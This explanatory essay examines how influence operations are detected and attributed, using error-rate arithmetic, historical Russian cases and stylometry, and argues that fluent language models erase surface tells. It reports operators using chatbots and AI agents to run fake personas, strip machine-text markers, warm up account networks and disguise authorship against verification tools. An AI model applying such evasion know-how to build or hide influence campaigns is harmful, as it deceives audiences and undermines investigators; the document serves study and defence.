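# Why detection based on surface tells fails as language models improve

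## What detectors look for and how often they are wrong

Detecting disguised authorship means finding out who or what really wrote a text, runs an account or visits a website. Social media companies, researchers and governments do it mainly to expose influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway an audience while hiding who is behind them. The easiest evidence has long been in the writing itself, such as a grammar mistake typical of Russian speakers or a stock phrase that appears in many accounts. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently in many languages and change their style on request, which makes this evidence much easier to remove. Whether detection still works without it depends on what other evidence there is and how often each kind misleads.

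An invented account can illustrate four kinds of evidence that detectors look for. "Megan Doyle" describes herself on X as a school nurse in Ohio and complains most days about electricity prices, but a marketing firm abroad runs her account and forty others for a client. A surface tell is a feature of wording, grammar or style, and one could expose her if she made a mistake no native speaker would make or accidentally pasted in a chatbot's refusal. Behavioural signals are evidence from what an account does and when. Megan posts only during office hours seven time zones east of Ohio, and she answers long comments within five seconds. Network signals are evidence from links or unlikely similarities between several accounts. She and thirty of the others repeatedly share the same link within two minutes. Infrastructure signals come from servers, domains, devices and payments. All of the accounts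 log in through one rented server, and the card that pays for it also paid for the news site they promote.

Any reader of X can study Megan's wording, when she posts and the links she shares, but only X can see her logins, and only the hosting company and the bank can see the payments.

AI is now routine in operations like this one. All the influence networks in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) used some generative AI, from profile photos to software that writes and posts large numbers of comments. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, described hundreds of AI agents that opened and ran fake accounts for Iranian, Chinese and Israeli campaigns. These agents are language models connected to tools, so they can take actions over many steps. Meta, however, had not yet seen such systems in extensive use.

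### Four questions behind the word "bot"

People who suspect Megan will probably ask whether she is a bot. That question combines four others: whether a machine wrote the text, whether the accounts act together, who runs them, and whether a person or an autonomous agent is operating them.

Even if a detector correctly finds that a language model wrote Megan's posts, a real nurse who is unsure of her spelling could have used the same chatbot to write them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, who used Claude to turn local news into Russian-language articles. The articles appeared on the outlet's Telegram channel and on the news agency RIA Novosti, so the machine-written text reached readers through established media. A perfect detector of machine text would also miss deceptive posts that people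 wrote themselves. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that the operators of 35 Iran-linked accounts, some posing as everyday Americans, made some of their content with AI.

Coordination is also distinct from automation. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) links two accounts when they show "unexpectedly similar behaviors", and its case studies include coordination that does not imply automation. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) compared how tightly groups of Twitter accounts coordinated with their scores from Botometer, a program that rates how bot-like an account is, and found almost no correlation, though Botometer's serious faults weaken this result. In one tightly coordinated group, Twitter had suspended fewer of the accounts that coordinated most, which may point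 to a genuine grassroots campaign. Volunteers who agree to post at six o'clock look a lot like Megan and her forty colleagues. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) notes that researchers have had good results in finding coordination but only limited results in telling whether it is authentic. Many studies deal with this by treating a high bot score as a sign of inauthenticity, but the survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) points out that trolls deceive people without automation, while some bots openly declare themselves and do no harm.

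Analysts have separate frameworks for attribution, which is a judgement, with a stated level of confidence, about who is responsible for the accounts. More than one party can be responsible. Anthropic traced about 70 fake local news sites, and more than 250 fake commenting accounts on X, to a French advertising agency, but could not confirm which customers had paid for the work. The political slant of the articles was a poor guide because the network rewrote the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. Guesses based on politics also went wrong after strikes on data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company. Viral claims involving the AfD, MAGA and Reform UK suggested that the strikes had silenced Russian bots, but *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, by the network analysis firm Graphika, found no notable decline.

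Even proof that software operates an account doesn't show what kind of software it is. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. An account that runs on such code follows an ordinary script, even though a chatbot wrote it, whereas an agent chooses its own next step. In a case that Anthropic links to the Iranian opposition group MEK, an agent read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copied his style and held live political conversations with his contacts. A comparison of writing styles might well have identified the activist as the author. A human committee also approved the operation's output. Even when investigators knew that agents had run the campaigns in the Times article, they still had to trace the owners separately. They attributed the Chinese and Iranian campaigns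 to states and two Israeli ones to private companies.

### Error rates and base rates

Most automatic detectors give each case a score and flag those that score above a chosen threshold. A flagged innocent case is a false positive, and a missed real case is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the detector flags. Raising the threshold lowers this rate but makes the detector miss more real cases.

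To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of real cases caught against the share of innocent cases flagged at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the detector scores a random real case above a random innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC does not account for the base rate, the share of examined cases that really are what the detector looks for.

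Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to an operation. A detector catches 95% of them and has a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 950 real accounts, and it also flags 1% of the 999,000 innocent ones, which is 9,990. Of its 10,940 flags, about 9% are right. In general, if *p* is the base rate, *t* the share of real cases caught and *f* the false positive rate, the share of correct flags is

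*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The same detector looks very different at other base rates:

| Share of accounts that are real cases | Real accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 5% | 47,500 | 9,500 | 83% |
| 15% | 142,500 | 8,500 | 94% |

The 5% row is realistic for fake accounts in general. In a report under the EU's disinformation code, Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. Accounts from a single operation are much rarer. The Iranian network that Axios described had 35 accounts, so even one in a thousand is a high estimate for a large platform.

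A second kind of evidence makes flags much more accurate if its errors are independent of the first's. If the platform looks for shared servers among the 10,940 accounts flagged for their wording, with the same error rates, about 900 correctly flagged accounts and 100 innocent ones remain, so 90% of the flags are right. The second check helps less if both checks wrongly flag the same people, such as campaigners who all work from one office.

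Research on Twitter bots shows what happens when people ignore this arithmetic. Social scientists used Botometer for years to estimate how many accounts in a debate were automated. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) ran it for three months on 4,134 accounts already labelled as human or automated, including American and German politicians. Most of the bots made no attempt to hide that they were automated, so these were easy cases. The AUROC was 0.85, and it stayed there when they resampled the data so that bots made up 15% of accounts, an earlier estimate for Twitter as a whole. But at a score threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study of German party followers had used, 41% of the flagged accounts were human and Botometer missed around 80% of the bots, even though those figures imply a false positive rate of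 only about 2.5%. With German politicians as the human group, 76% of the flagged accounts were human.

In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) checked by hand a sample of the 197,971 accounts that a study of vaccine tweets had counted as bots. They took every 1,500th account and examined the 121 that still existed. Of these, 116 were human-operated with no sign of automation, and many belonged to doctors and health researchers. The other five used harmless automation. Gallwitz and Kreil had also found in April 2018 that Botometer, at its usual threshold, flagged 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter. A year later the figure was 0.4%, and they suspected that the politicians' accounts had since been added to the training data as examples of humans. If so, the improvement is little evidence of how well the program classifies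 accounts it wasn't trained on. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* cites an AUROC of 0.99 for a later version under experimental conditions, yet in May 2022 Gallwitz and Kreil still saw Joe Biden's account score 3.8 on Botometer's five-point scale, where 2.5 was the usual cut-off for a bot.

They also object to counting flags to measure how common bots are. The count depends largely on the threshold, and choosing a sensible threshold requires knowing how common bots are, which is what the count is supposed to measure. An analyst who knows the error rates exactly can correct the count by subtracting *f* from the share of accounts flagged, then dividing by *t* − *f*. In the example above, 1.094% of accounts carry a flag, and the formula correctly gives 0.1%. But nobody knows the error rates for a new group of users precisely enough for this to work. If the analyst believes the false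 positive rate is 1.1% when it is really 1%, the estimate drops below zero.

Checking accounts by hand can also fail in 2026, because AI can fake the evidence that checkers rely on. Gallwitz and Kreil treated natural conversation as a sign that an account was human, and looked for the person behind it through photographs, LinkedIn pages and similar sources. That was reasonable in 2022, when they had not yet seen a credible example of a malicious social bot. Meta now describes fake personas with matching AI-generated photos, videos, biographies and even research articles.

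### What a signal costs to remove

Researchers measure error rates on the operators they have already encountered. An operator who learns of a signal can change it, so a further test of each signal is how much money and effort it takes to remove or fake, and whether that amount falls as models improve.

An operator can remove Megan's wording with one line of instructions. Anthropic found operators who told Claude to strip the marks of automated text, and others who kept lists of banned words in their agents' memory files. Better models follow such instructions more reliably, so evasion is getting easier. If it cuts the share of operators' accounts caught from 95% to 20%, the detector in the example flags 200 of them along with the same 9,990 innocent accounts, and only 2% of its flags are right. The false positive rate can also rise as more ordinary people draft their posts with a chatbot,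 even if operators do nothing.

Operators can schedule posts to appear at plausible hours, but a believable account history takes longer to create. In another of Anthropic's cases, the builders of an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia used Claude to engineer a network of about a thousand fake accounts, with a warm-up period for each and regular changes of cookies and internet addresses. Here too, Claude did much of the work.

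Coordination is harder for operators to give up, because it is what the client pays for. The French agency's sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. A model can vary the wording, and the operator can spread the articles over a week, but spreading them out makes the campaign somewhat less effective. Giving every account a separate server, phone number and payment card costs money however good the model is, although an AI agent can set them up. Meta says it found its latest networks through behavioural, technical and network signals that are "difficult to mask entirely, even with AI". This is useful evidence because Meta has unusual access, but it comes only from the networks that Meta caught.

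Faking matters most for attribution. If anyone can have a model write English with the mistakes a Russian speaker would make, those mistakes are no longer evidence that the writer is Russian, even when they are genuine. Hacking has changed in a similar way. Skilled work used to suggest a state with money and staff, but Anthropic's investigators say that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because lone criminals with AI agents run campaigns that once took a team.

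Some operators fail to conceal themselves even when doing so takes little effort. The Iranian propagandists whom Anthropic banned had used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide where they were, but then repeatedly told Claude their locations, institutions and jobs.

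## How analysts attributed influence operations before fluent text was free

Until chatbots became widely available in late 2022, an influence operation needed people who could write in its audience's language, and many operations used people who wrote it badly. Their mistakes helped investigators, but in three well-documented Russian operations between 2014 and 2020, language errors were never enough to identify the operator. Investigators used payment records and server logs to identify the operator in two cases, and Graphika could not name the operator in the third.

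### From clues to a named culprit

Investigators often start from one suspicious account and work outwards. The disinformation researcher Camille François sorts what they find under three headings: Actor (who is behind the accounts), Behaviour (how the accounts operate) and Content (what they post). Nimmo's *Network analysis and attribution* turns these headings into a checklist for each new account or website. The investigator records its registration details and creation date, then its habits, then its text and images, and looks for a combination that other accounts share.

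To judge how far to trust the clues this scheme organises, many analysts use the framework in *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022), written for two research centres, one of them NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. Technical evidence includes internet addresses, domain registrations and payments. Behavioural evidence is how the accounts post, share and hide. Contextual evidence covers the content, its timing and the politics around it, including who benefits. For Megan Doyle, the invented nurse, the shared server would be technical evidence, the links that thirty accounts share within two minutes would be behavioural, and her interest in electricity prices would be contextual. Each kind can come from public sources, a company's private data or secret intelligence. Before naming anyone, analysts also assess the legal and ethical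 risks, because an accusation can expose a source or lead to a libel suit.

Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) uses the same three categories but leaves out secret intelligence. Both frameworks classify language as contextual evidence, the category that depends most on interpretation.

Even before fluent text was free, language was a minor part of attribution. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 reports on influence operations from 24 organisations and found linguistic analysis in 24% of the reports and political context in 83%. Only 19 reports made their own attribution, while 26 repeated someone else's, ten added evidence to an outside attribution, and four named nobody. Pamment and Smith concluded that most attributions came from platforms, chiefly Twitter and Facebook, which rarely published the technical data behind them. A report could therefore discuss Russian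 grammar at length even though the original attribution to Russia was based on a login record its writers had never seen.

Analysts also state how confident they are. Microsoft uses definitions from US intelligence. High confidence means good information supports a solid judgement, which may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is credible but not good enough, or not well enough corroborated, for high confidence. Low confidence means the information is fragmentary or questionable. These levels describe the quality of the evidence. Other scales give probabilities, but the same word can mean different probabilities on different scales. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) shows that a likelihood of 70% is "medium" on a common standard for sharing threat data but "high" on two scales for influence operations. It recommends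 that analysts define every level they use and list the gaps in their evidence.

Smith and colleagues tested the framework on real Russian campaigns. Their most complete case concerns claims in 2023 that Ukraine's leaders were corrupt. Analysts collected more than 130,000 messages about corruption and picked out 86 clusters that looked like parts of a campaign. Several Telegram channels, some posing as local Ukrainian media, reposted the same items within one to three minutes. In one incident, 11 accounts left 19 comments on Ukrainian news pages that matched templates from a channel called Digital Army of Russia. The stories echoed Russian state media and became more frequent after President Zelenskyy visited the United States in December. Smith and colleagues had no payment records or contracts, but they concluded with high confidence (at least 80%) that the campaign was "state-shaped to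 state-coordinated" by Russia.

Those terms come from a ten-step scale of state responsibility that Jason Healey designed for cyberattacks. In a state-shaped operation, outsiders are in control and officials give them some support, perhaps informally. In a state-coordinated one, the government coordinates the outsiders and helps them, often in secret. To show that a state ordered an operation, analysts need proof of command, usually from private or secret records.

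The case didn't depend on bad grammar, but the 80% looks generous. Smith and colleagues ask for independent indicators from at least two categories, yet they count simultaneous posting as technical evidence and coordinated posting as behavioural evidence, and these are largely the same observation. The analysts also chose the 86 clusters partly because the stories matched Kremlin messaging, so that match is not independent evidence of Russian involvement. The comment templates are better evidence because they connect the accounts to a channel that gives instructions.

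### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg that ran fake American accounts and groups on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. Its employees made many mistakes in English. In October 2016 their Instagram account Woke Blacks warned against settling for "the lesser of two devils". An email to activists in Florida introduced a community "named as" Being Patriotic and described the election's winner as "predestined by purple states".

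These examples come from the US indictment of February 2018, which the BBC's *Russia-Trump inquiry* reproduces in full. Prosecutors quoted the messages to show what the agency did, and used other records to show who did it. Concord, a group of companies under the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, paid for the work through about 14 bank accounts in its affiliates' names and labelled the payments as software support. By September 2016 the agency's monthly budget request to Concord was more than 73 million roubles, or over $1.25 million, for a project that targeted Russians as well as foreigners. More than 80 employees worked on the American audience. They connected through servers in the United States to hide their location and opened PayPal accounts with the social security numbers and birth dates of real Americans. In September 2017 one employee, Irina Kaverzina, wrote to a relative that the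 FBI had "busted our activity" and that she and her colleagues were covering their tracks.

With this evidence the prosecutors could name 13 people, describe their jobs and say who paid them. These were allegations that no trial tested, but odd English alone could not have supported allegations this detailed. Outside researchers also had no access to much of the material. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies* credits Facebook, Oath, PayPal and Twitter with "exceptional cooperation".

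The mistakes did little to warn readers. An account posing as Tennessee's Republican Party gained more than 100,000 followers, and the agency persuaded one American to build a cage on a flatbed truck for a rally and another to portray Hillary Clinton in a prison uniform. Kaverzina boasted that "the Americans believed that it was written by their people". To achieve this, the agency had managers check that posts looked authentic, scheduled day and night shifts to match American time zones, and used lists of US holidays to decide what to post and when.

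Even the bank accounts didn't link the agency directly to the Russian government. Pamment and Smith note that the state did not own the agency, though it probably acted on the state's behalf or under instructions. Careful writers therefore had to connect the two without claiming a chain of command that nobody had publicly proved.

### Guccifer 2.0

On 14 June 2016 the Democratic National Committee, which runs the US Democratic Party, announced that Russian government hackers had broken into its network. A day later a blogger who called himself Guccifer 2.0 claimed he had done it alone, and soon told reporters that he was Romanian.

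Language evidence was useful almost immediately. Motherboard's *Why Does DNC Hacker Guccifer 2.0 Talk Like This* examined his Romanian messages and often broken English for clues to his origins. According to Law & Crime, he answered questions in Romanian only in short sentences full of grammatical mistakes, while The Daily Beast's *DNC Hacker Unmasked* reports that he refused to speak it. Either account fits poorly with his claim to be Romanian. His bad Romanian was strong evidence against that claim, because a native speaker should write the language well, but it was much weaker evidence of who he really was, since hardly anyone outside Romania and Moldova does.

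A linguist Motherboard consulted thought Guccifer 2.0 might be Moldovan, because many Moldovans speak both Romanian and Russian. Then, at the end of June, a new post appeared in much better English. In Motherboard's *DNC Hacker Guccifer 2.0 Denies Russian Link*, a security researcher known as Pwn All The Things suspected that someone else had written it, and noticed that the English got worse in technical passages, as it would if the writer had used a translator. Analysts didn't know how many people had made the mistakes they were studying, or whether a program had made some of them.

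Several of the documents Guccifer 2.0 released had last been edited by someone with a Cyrillic user name, which appeared to refer to Felix Dzerzhinsky, the founder of the early Soviet secret police, according to an article archived by News Sniffer. When an interviewer confronted him with Russian metadata in a document, he called it his "watermark", as if he had left it there on purpose. This was probably a lie, but analysts could not disprove it from the files alone, because anyone can type a Russian user name into a word processor.

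Better evidence became public in 2018. In March, *The Mysterious DNC Hacker Has Been Confirmed as a Russian Intelligence Front* (Morris, 2018) described Guccifer 2.0 as a front for Russian military intelligence, the GRU. The persona's operator had reportedly once logged in without a VPN and left a Moscow IP address in a social media company's records. In July the U.S. Department of Justice (2018) charged 12 GRU officers. According to the indictment, between 4:19 and 4:56 pm on 15 June 2016 the conspirators used a GRU unit's Moscow server to search for phrases including "some hundred sheets", "think twice about" and "worldwide known". They also searched in Russian for "widely known translation", apparently to find the English for "widely known". At 7:02 pm that day, Guccifer 2.0 published its first blog post, which contained all three English phrases.

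The bad English was useful because it was rare. Many people might search for "think twice about", but very few would search for "some hundred sheets", so its appearance in the post two hours later was unlikely to be a coincidence. Investigators could see the match only because they had the server's records. To everyone else, the phrase just looked like a foreigner's mistake. Today the same officer could ask a chatbot to polish the post instead of running these searches, though the AI company might have a record of the request.

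The prosecutors also had links that didn't depend on how Guccifer 2.0 wrote. The conspirators used one pool of bitcoin to pay for both the VPN account they used to log in to the persona's Twitter account and the Malaysian server that hosted DCLeaks, a website for stolen emails. They had tried to avoid such a trail by buying services through hundreds of email accounts.

### Secondary Infektion

The operators of Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that spread forged documents from 2014 into 2020, hid themselves better. Nimmo, François and colleagues (2020), in *Exposing Secondary Infektion*, found at least 2,500 pieces of its content in seven languages on more than 300 platforms. The operators used proxy servers and internet-based phone numbers, and from mid-2016 they relied heavily on single-use accounts, which they abandoned after one post. Graphika's *The Techniques* gives the example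 of an account on a German forum that the operators created, used and abandoned within seven minutes. Such an account has no contacts, daily posting pattern or history for an analyst to study. It also has no followers, and Graphika's *UK Trade Leaks & Secondary Infektion* suggests that this secrecy was one reason the stories reached so few people.

Analysts had to rely heavily on the texts and the forgeries. Graphika collected about 250 images, almost all of them suspected fakes, and many contained basic errors. A letter supposedly from Spain's foreign minister misspelled his name in the signature. Another bore the name "Jan-Olof Lindt", but the head of Sweden's defence research agency was called Jan-Olof Lind.

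The operators made mistakes in every language except Russian. Graphika's *Lessons Learned and Questions Unanswered* lists several English mistakes typical of Russian speakers, in the use of "a" and "the" ("first the Europe, then the world"), word order in questions ("Why the truth is concealed?") and possessives ("3.15 million Germany's new citizens").

Mistakes like these helped analysts find posts and connect them. Graphika linked a petition about the 2018 Winter Olympics to the operation because it combined the "trademark language errors" with talking points from earlier stories. Misspellings also make good search terms. A suspected Russian operation wrote "Solsbury" for Salisbury, the English city where the former spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned. Nimmo found that searching for the misspelling returned far fewer results than searching for the correct name, but a much higher share of them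 were useful.

The single-use accounts eventually became recognisable. Shortly before the British election of December 2019, anonymous accounts circulated leaked documents about trade talks between Britain and the United States. Graphika and Reuters showed that the accounts matched the operation's pattern, and Reddit confirmed the link.

Facebook first attributed the operation to Russia in May 2019, based on technical signals. Graphika then found that the content fitted this attribution. The operation first attacked Turkey on 1 December 2015, a week after Turkey shot down a Russian jet. Graphika used the language errors only as corroboration, calling them "wholly insufficient for attribution alone", and could not identify the organisation responsible. Free Russia Forum's *The Russian Disinfo Operation You Never Heard About* (2020) reports that Graphika also tracked the operation with another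 digital fingerprint, which it declined to describe, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much the errors contributed.

To avoid blaming innocent users, Graphika kept only content that shared a strong set of features, including the same linguistic quirks. The errors therefore look so consistent partly because of how Graphika chose the posts. If the operation also employed someone who wrote excellent English, Graphika was more likely to leave out that person's work.

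Graphika concluded from the errors that the operation probably had writers in at least seven languages, which suggested considerable resources. The texts were too clumsy for native speakers but too fluent for the machine translation of the time. The same conclusion would not hold today, because one person with a chatbot can produce text in all seven languages.

### What a language error can prove

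Russian has no words for "a" and "the", so Russian speakers often leave them out of English sentences or put them in the wrong place. These errors are evidence of the writer's first language, but Polish and Ukrainian have no articles either, and millions of native Russian speakers live outside Russia. They aren't evidence of who employs the writer. Graphika found the same errors in Secondary Infektion and in the Internet Research Agency's posts, even though the two operations worked in very different ways. An unusual error can connect two posts, as "some hundred sheets" did, but it can't show whether a government ordered, encouraged or merely ignored them.

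Operators can also plant errors. Microsoft warns of "false flag" operations, in which one country imitates another's motives and background. In 2019 the Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank, described a Latvian operation that copied Secondary Infektion's tactics. Before language models, however, faking convincing mistakes took some skill. A forger had to know which errors Russians make and keep making them, so a pattern across hundreds of texts was much harder to fake than a single slip. A forger can now use a model to keep up that pattern indefinitely.

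Suppose an analyst thinks, before reading the posts, that there is a 25% chance that Russians run an operation. If English errors typical of Russian speakers appear in 80% of Russian operations and 4% of others, finding them raises the chance to 87%, and finding none lowers it to about 6%. Now suppose most Russian operators let a language model correct their English, so that only 10% of their operations contain the errors, while imitators raise the share among other operations to 10%. The chance then stays at 25% whether the analyst finds errors or not. If imitation became more common, the errors would count slightly against a Russian author.

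Analysts who miss this change could do real harm. Smith, Bateman and Jackson (2022) warn in *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* that a wrong attribution can lead platforms to censor genuine users or governments to impose sanctions on mistaken grounds. People whose written English shows traces of Russian, such as emigrants who argue about politics online, are most at risk.

The Internet Research Agency had to staff a night shift to post on American time, and Secondary Infektion gave up any chance of building an audience so that its accounts would have no history. Correcting grammar takes almost no effort by comparison, and it also makes posts more convincing. The loss of language errors as evidence most affects independent researchers, who see mostly public posts and for whom these errors were among the few clues they could check themselves. Facebook attributed Secondary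 Infektion from its own technical data and could do so again even if the English were perfect.

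## Identifying an author by writing style

English errors typical of Russian speakers are weak evidence of who wrote a text, because millions of people make them. Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, can find combinations of habits that only one person is likely to have, even in prose without mistakes. In the blog post *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives the example of "since" and "because", which are nearly interchangeable but which people use in different proportions. That proportion usually reveals less about a writer than the answer to one yes-or-no question, but many such habits together make a profile.

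The modern method dates from the early 1960s, when the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace studied the Federalist Papers, 85 anonymous essays written to persuade New York to ratify the American Constitution. Historians disagreed about who wrote 12 of them, but most studies of their style have pointed to James Madison.

### Measuring a style

The analyst first chooses which features to count. Function words, such as "the", "of" and "but", are a common choice because writers need them whatever the subject and rarely think about them. Analysts can also count punctuation and short sequences of characters, which capture word endings and spelling. *Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) used a set of 557 features, including 403 function words, 59 common two- and three-character sequences and eight features for punctuation.

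The analyst then counts each feature and divides the count by the length of the text, so that long and short texts are comparable. Many analysts mask the subject matter before counting, for example by replacing nouns and verbs with labels for their part of speech. Otherwise two posts about football might look alike only because both mention goalkeepers.

Simple counts of a stylistic feature can miss how a writer uses it. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, recall that Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie and emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists could tell that he used them for a different grammatical purpose than she had.

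Finally, the analyst compares the disputed text with each candidate's known writing. A standard way to do this is Burrows's Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows published in 2002. The analyst takes the *n* most common words in a reference collection by many writers and calculates the average rate *μᵢ* and standard deviation *σᵢ* of each word *i*. The standard deviation measures how much writers differ in their use of the word. If *fᵢ*(*T*) is the word's rate in a text *T*, its standardised rate is

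*zᵢ*(*T*) = (*fᵢ*(*T*) − *μᵢ*) / *σᵢ*.

Delta is the average gap between the standardised rates in the disputed text *T* and those in a candidate's writing *A*:

Δ(*T*, *A*) = (1/*n*) Σ |*zᵢ*(*T*) − *zᵢ*(*A*)|,

where the sum runs over all *n* words. The candidate with the smallest Delta is the best match.

Suppose an investigator suspects that one of two copywriters at the marketing firm, Anna and Ben, writes the posts of Megan Doyle, the invented nurse. Both have published articles in English under their own names. The investigator counts three words and works out their rates per 1,000 words:

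| Word | Average in reference texts | Standard deviation | Megan's posts | Anna's articles | Ben's articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50 | 10 | 60 | 55 | 60 |
| and | 28 | 4 | 26 | 24 | 30 |
| but | 5 | 1 | 7 | 6.5 | 4 |

The standardised rates are 1, −0.5 and 2 for Megan, 0.5, −1 and 1.5 for Anna, and 1, 0.5 and −1 for Ben. Anna's gap from Megan is 0.5 on every word, so her Delta is 0.5. Ben's gaps are 0, 1 and 3, so his Delta is 1.33 and Anna is the better match. Without standardising, Ben would have been a slightly closer match, because his raw rates differ from Megan's by 7 in total and Anna's differ by 7.5. Delta gives more weight to "but" because most writers use it at nearly the same rate, and Ben uses it far less than Megan does. Three words are too few for a real case, and analysts normally use a hundred or more.

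### Attribution and verification

Delta would have picked Anna or Ben even if a third colleague had written the posts. In stylometry, attribution means choosing the most likely author from a list of candidates. Verification means deciding whether a particular person wrote a text, and it needs a threshold beyond which the analyst rejects the match.

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) set a threshold for deciding whether two Amazon product reviews of about 700 words were by the same person. They used LUAR, a neural network that converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts by the same person end up close together. Across pairs of reviews from 2,144 people, the average distance was 0.197 between reviews by the same person and 0.371 between reviews by different people, and a threshold of 0.265 separated the two groups best.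 The AUROC was 0.96, although some people's own reviews were as far apart as reviews by different people. Half of the pairs had a single author, a far higher share than in a search through thousands of people.

Forensic linguists often report a likelihood ratio instead of a yes or no. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect wrote the text than if someone else did. In the earlier example of Russian speakers' errors, it was 80% to 4%, or 20. Analysts usually take the logarithm, so that a positive number is evidence that the suspect wrote the text and a negative number is evidence that someone else did.

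Verification is hardest when the texts differ in kind and length. *Keep It Private* (2024) reports that in a 2022 competition on such texts, many entries did worse than a simple comparison of character sequences. With a lot of similar text, computers can be very accurate. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025), Stropkay, Chen and colleagues trained a separate small language model on the books of each of eight novelists, then measured how well each model predicted an unseen book. The model trained on the right author always predicted best. The researchers also confirmed that Ruth Plumly Thompson wrote the fifteenth *Oz* book, originally published under L. Frank Baum's name. But each model was trained on about 643,000 tokens, or word fragments, and an account like Megan's contains far less text.

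### From 300 authors to 100,000

Narayanan says researchers could distinguish about 300 authors by style before he and his colleagues began. *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) extended this to 100,000 bloggers. They had written an average of 20 posts each, according to Dark Reading's *How Anonymous Are Your Online Posts?* In the main test, the program received three posts without a name and ranked every blogger by how closely their other writing matched.

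The top guess was right 20% of the time, whereas a random guess would be right once in 100,000 tries. In 35% of cases the real author was among the top 20 guesses, which an investigator could check against other evidence. When the program could decline to answer if unsure, more than 80% of its answers were right, but it identified only about half as many authors. Accuracy fell only gradually as the number of authors grew, so a larger internet would not by itself have protected anonymous writers.

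Stylometry can also support a case that investigators have solved by other means. An American writer once posed as a Syrian woman on a blog called "Gay Girl in Damascus". Other forensic evidence exposed the fraud, and an analysis of style found a strong match between the blog and samples of the writer's own English. But copywriters who work for a foreign firm may never have published anything in English under their own names, in which case a search of 100,000 bloggers would find nothing or the wrong person.

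### Disguise by hand

Narayanan and colleagues warned that stylometry could unmask anonymous writers unless they took steps to obscure their style. Brennan and colleagues tested how hard it was to do so. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and kept the 45 of 100 submissions that followed the instructions. The participants had no training in stylometry and spent about an hour on the task.

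Each participant supplied at least 6,500 words of earlier formal writing, such as essays and work reports. They then wrote 500 words describing their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style. After that, they read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and described their own day in his style. The researchers used three programs to try to identify the writers, testing 1,000 random groups of each size from five to 40 people.

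On ordinary passages the programs reached accuracies of more than 95%. On the disguised passages, all but the program with 557 features did only about as well as chance. Up to 67% of the imitations passed as McCarthy's work, depending on the program. Machine-translating a passage into German or Japanese and back was a much less effective disguise, and it often changed the meaning.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of disguise, because some of the fall in accuracy may come from the change of subject. The participants' earlier writing was formal, the test passage described a neighbourhood, and nobody described a neighbourhood in their normal style for comparison. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) repeated the work. A database of replications lists the original calculations by Brennan and colleagues as reproducible but the overall outcome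 as "mixed". Still, small changes may be enough to make stylometry fail. Brennan and colleagues cite an experiment on the Federalist Papers in which 14 changes per 1,000 words shifted the attribution from Madison to Alexander Hamilton. That experiment altered only the word counts, not the essays, so it didn't test whether the changed text would still make sense.

### Disguise by language model

Early software for hiding an author's style damaged the text by replacing words with synonyms or translating passages back and forth between languages. *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting* (2025) lists ungrammatical sentences, unnatural phrasing and drifting meaning among the results. Language models largely avoid this damage. Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewrite long strings of unrelated text messages and tweets. When they read the results, they found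 that the model had kept the original content accurately.

Rewriting text with a language model can make its author much harder to recognise. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which attacks with open-source models hid the true author from verification programs in up to 92% of cases. That figure comes from the most successful of several attacks, so a typical attempt would do worse. But ordinary paraphrasing may leave an author's style intact, according to *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026).

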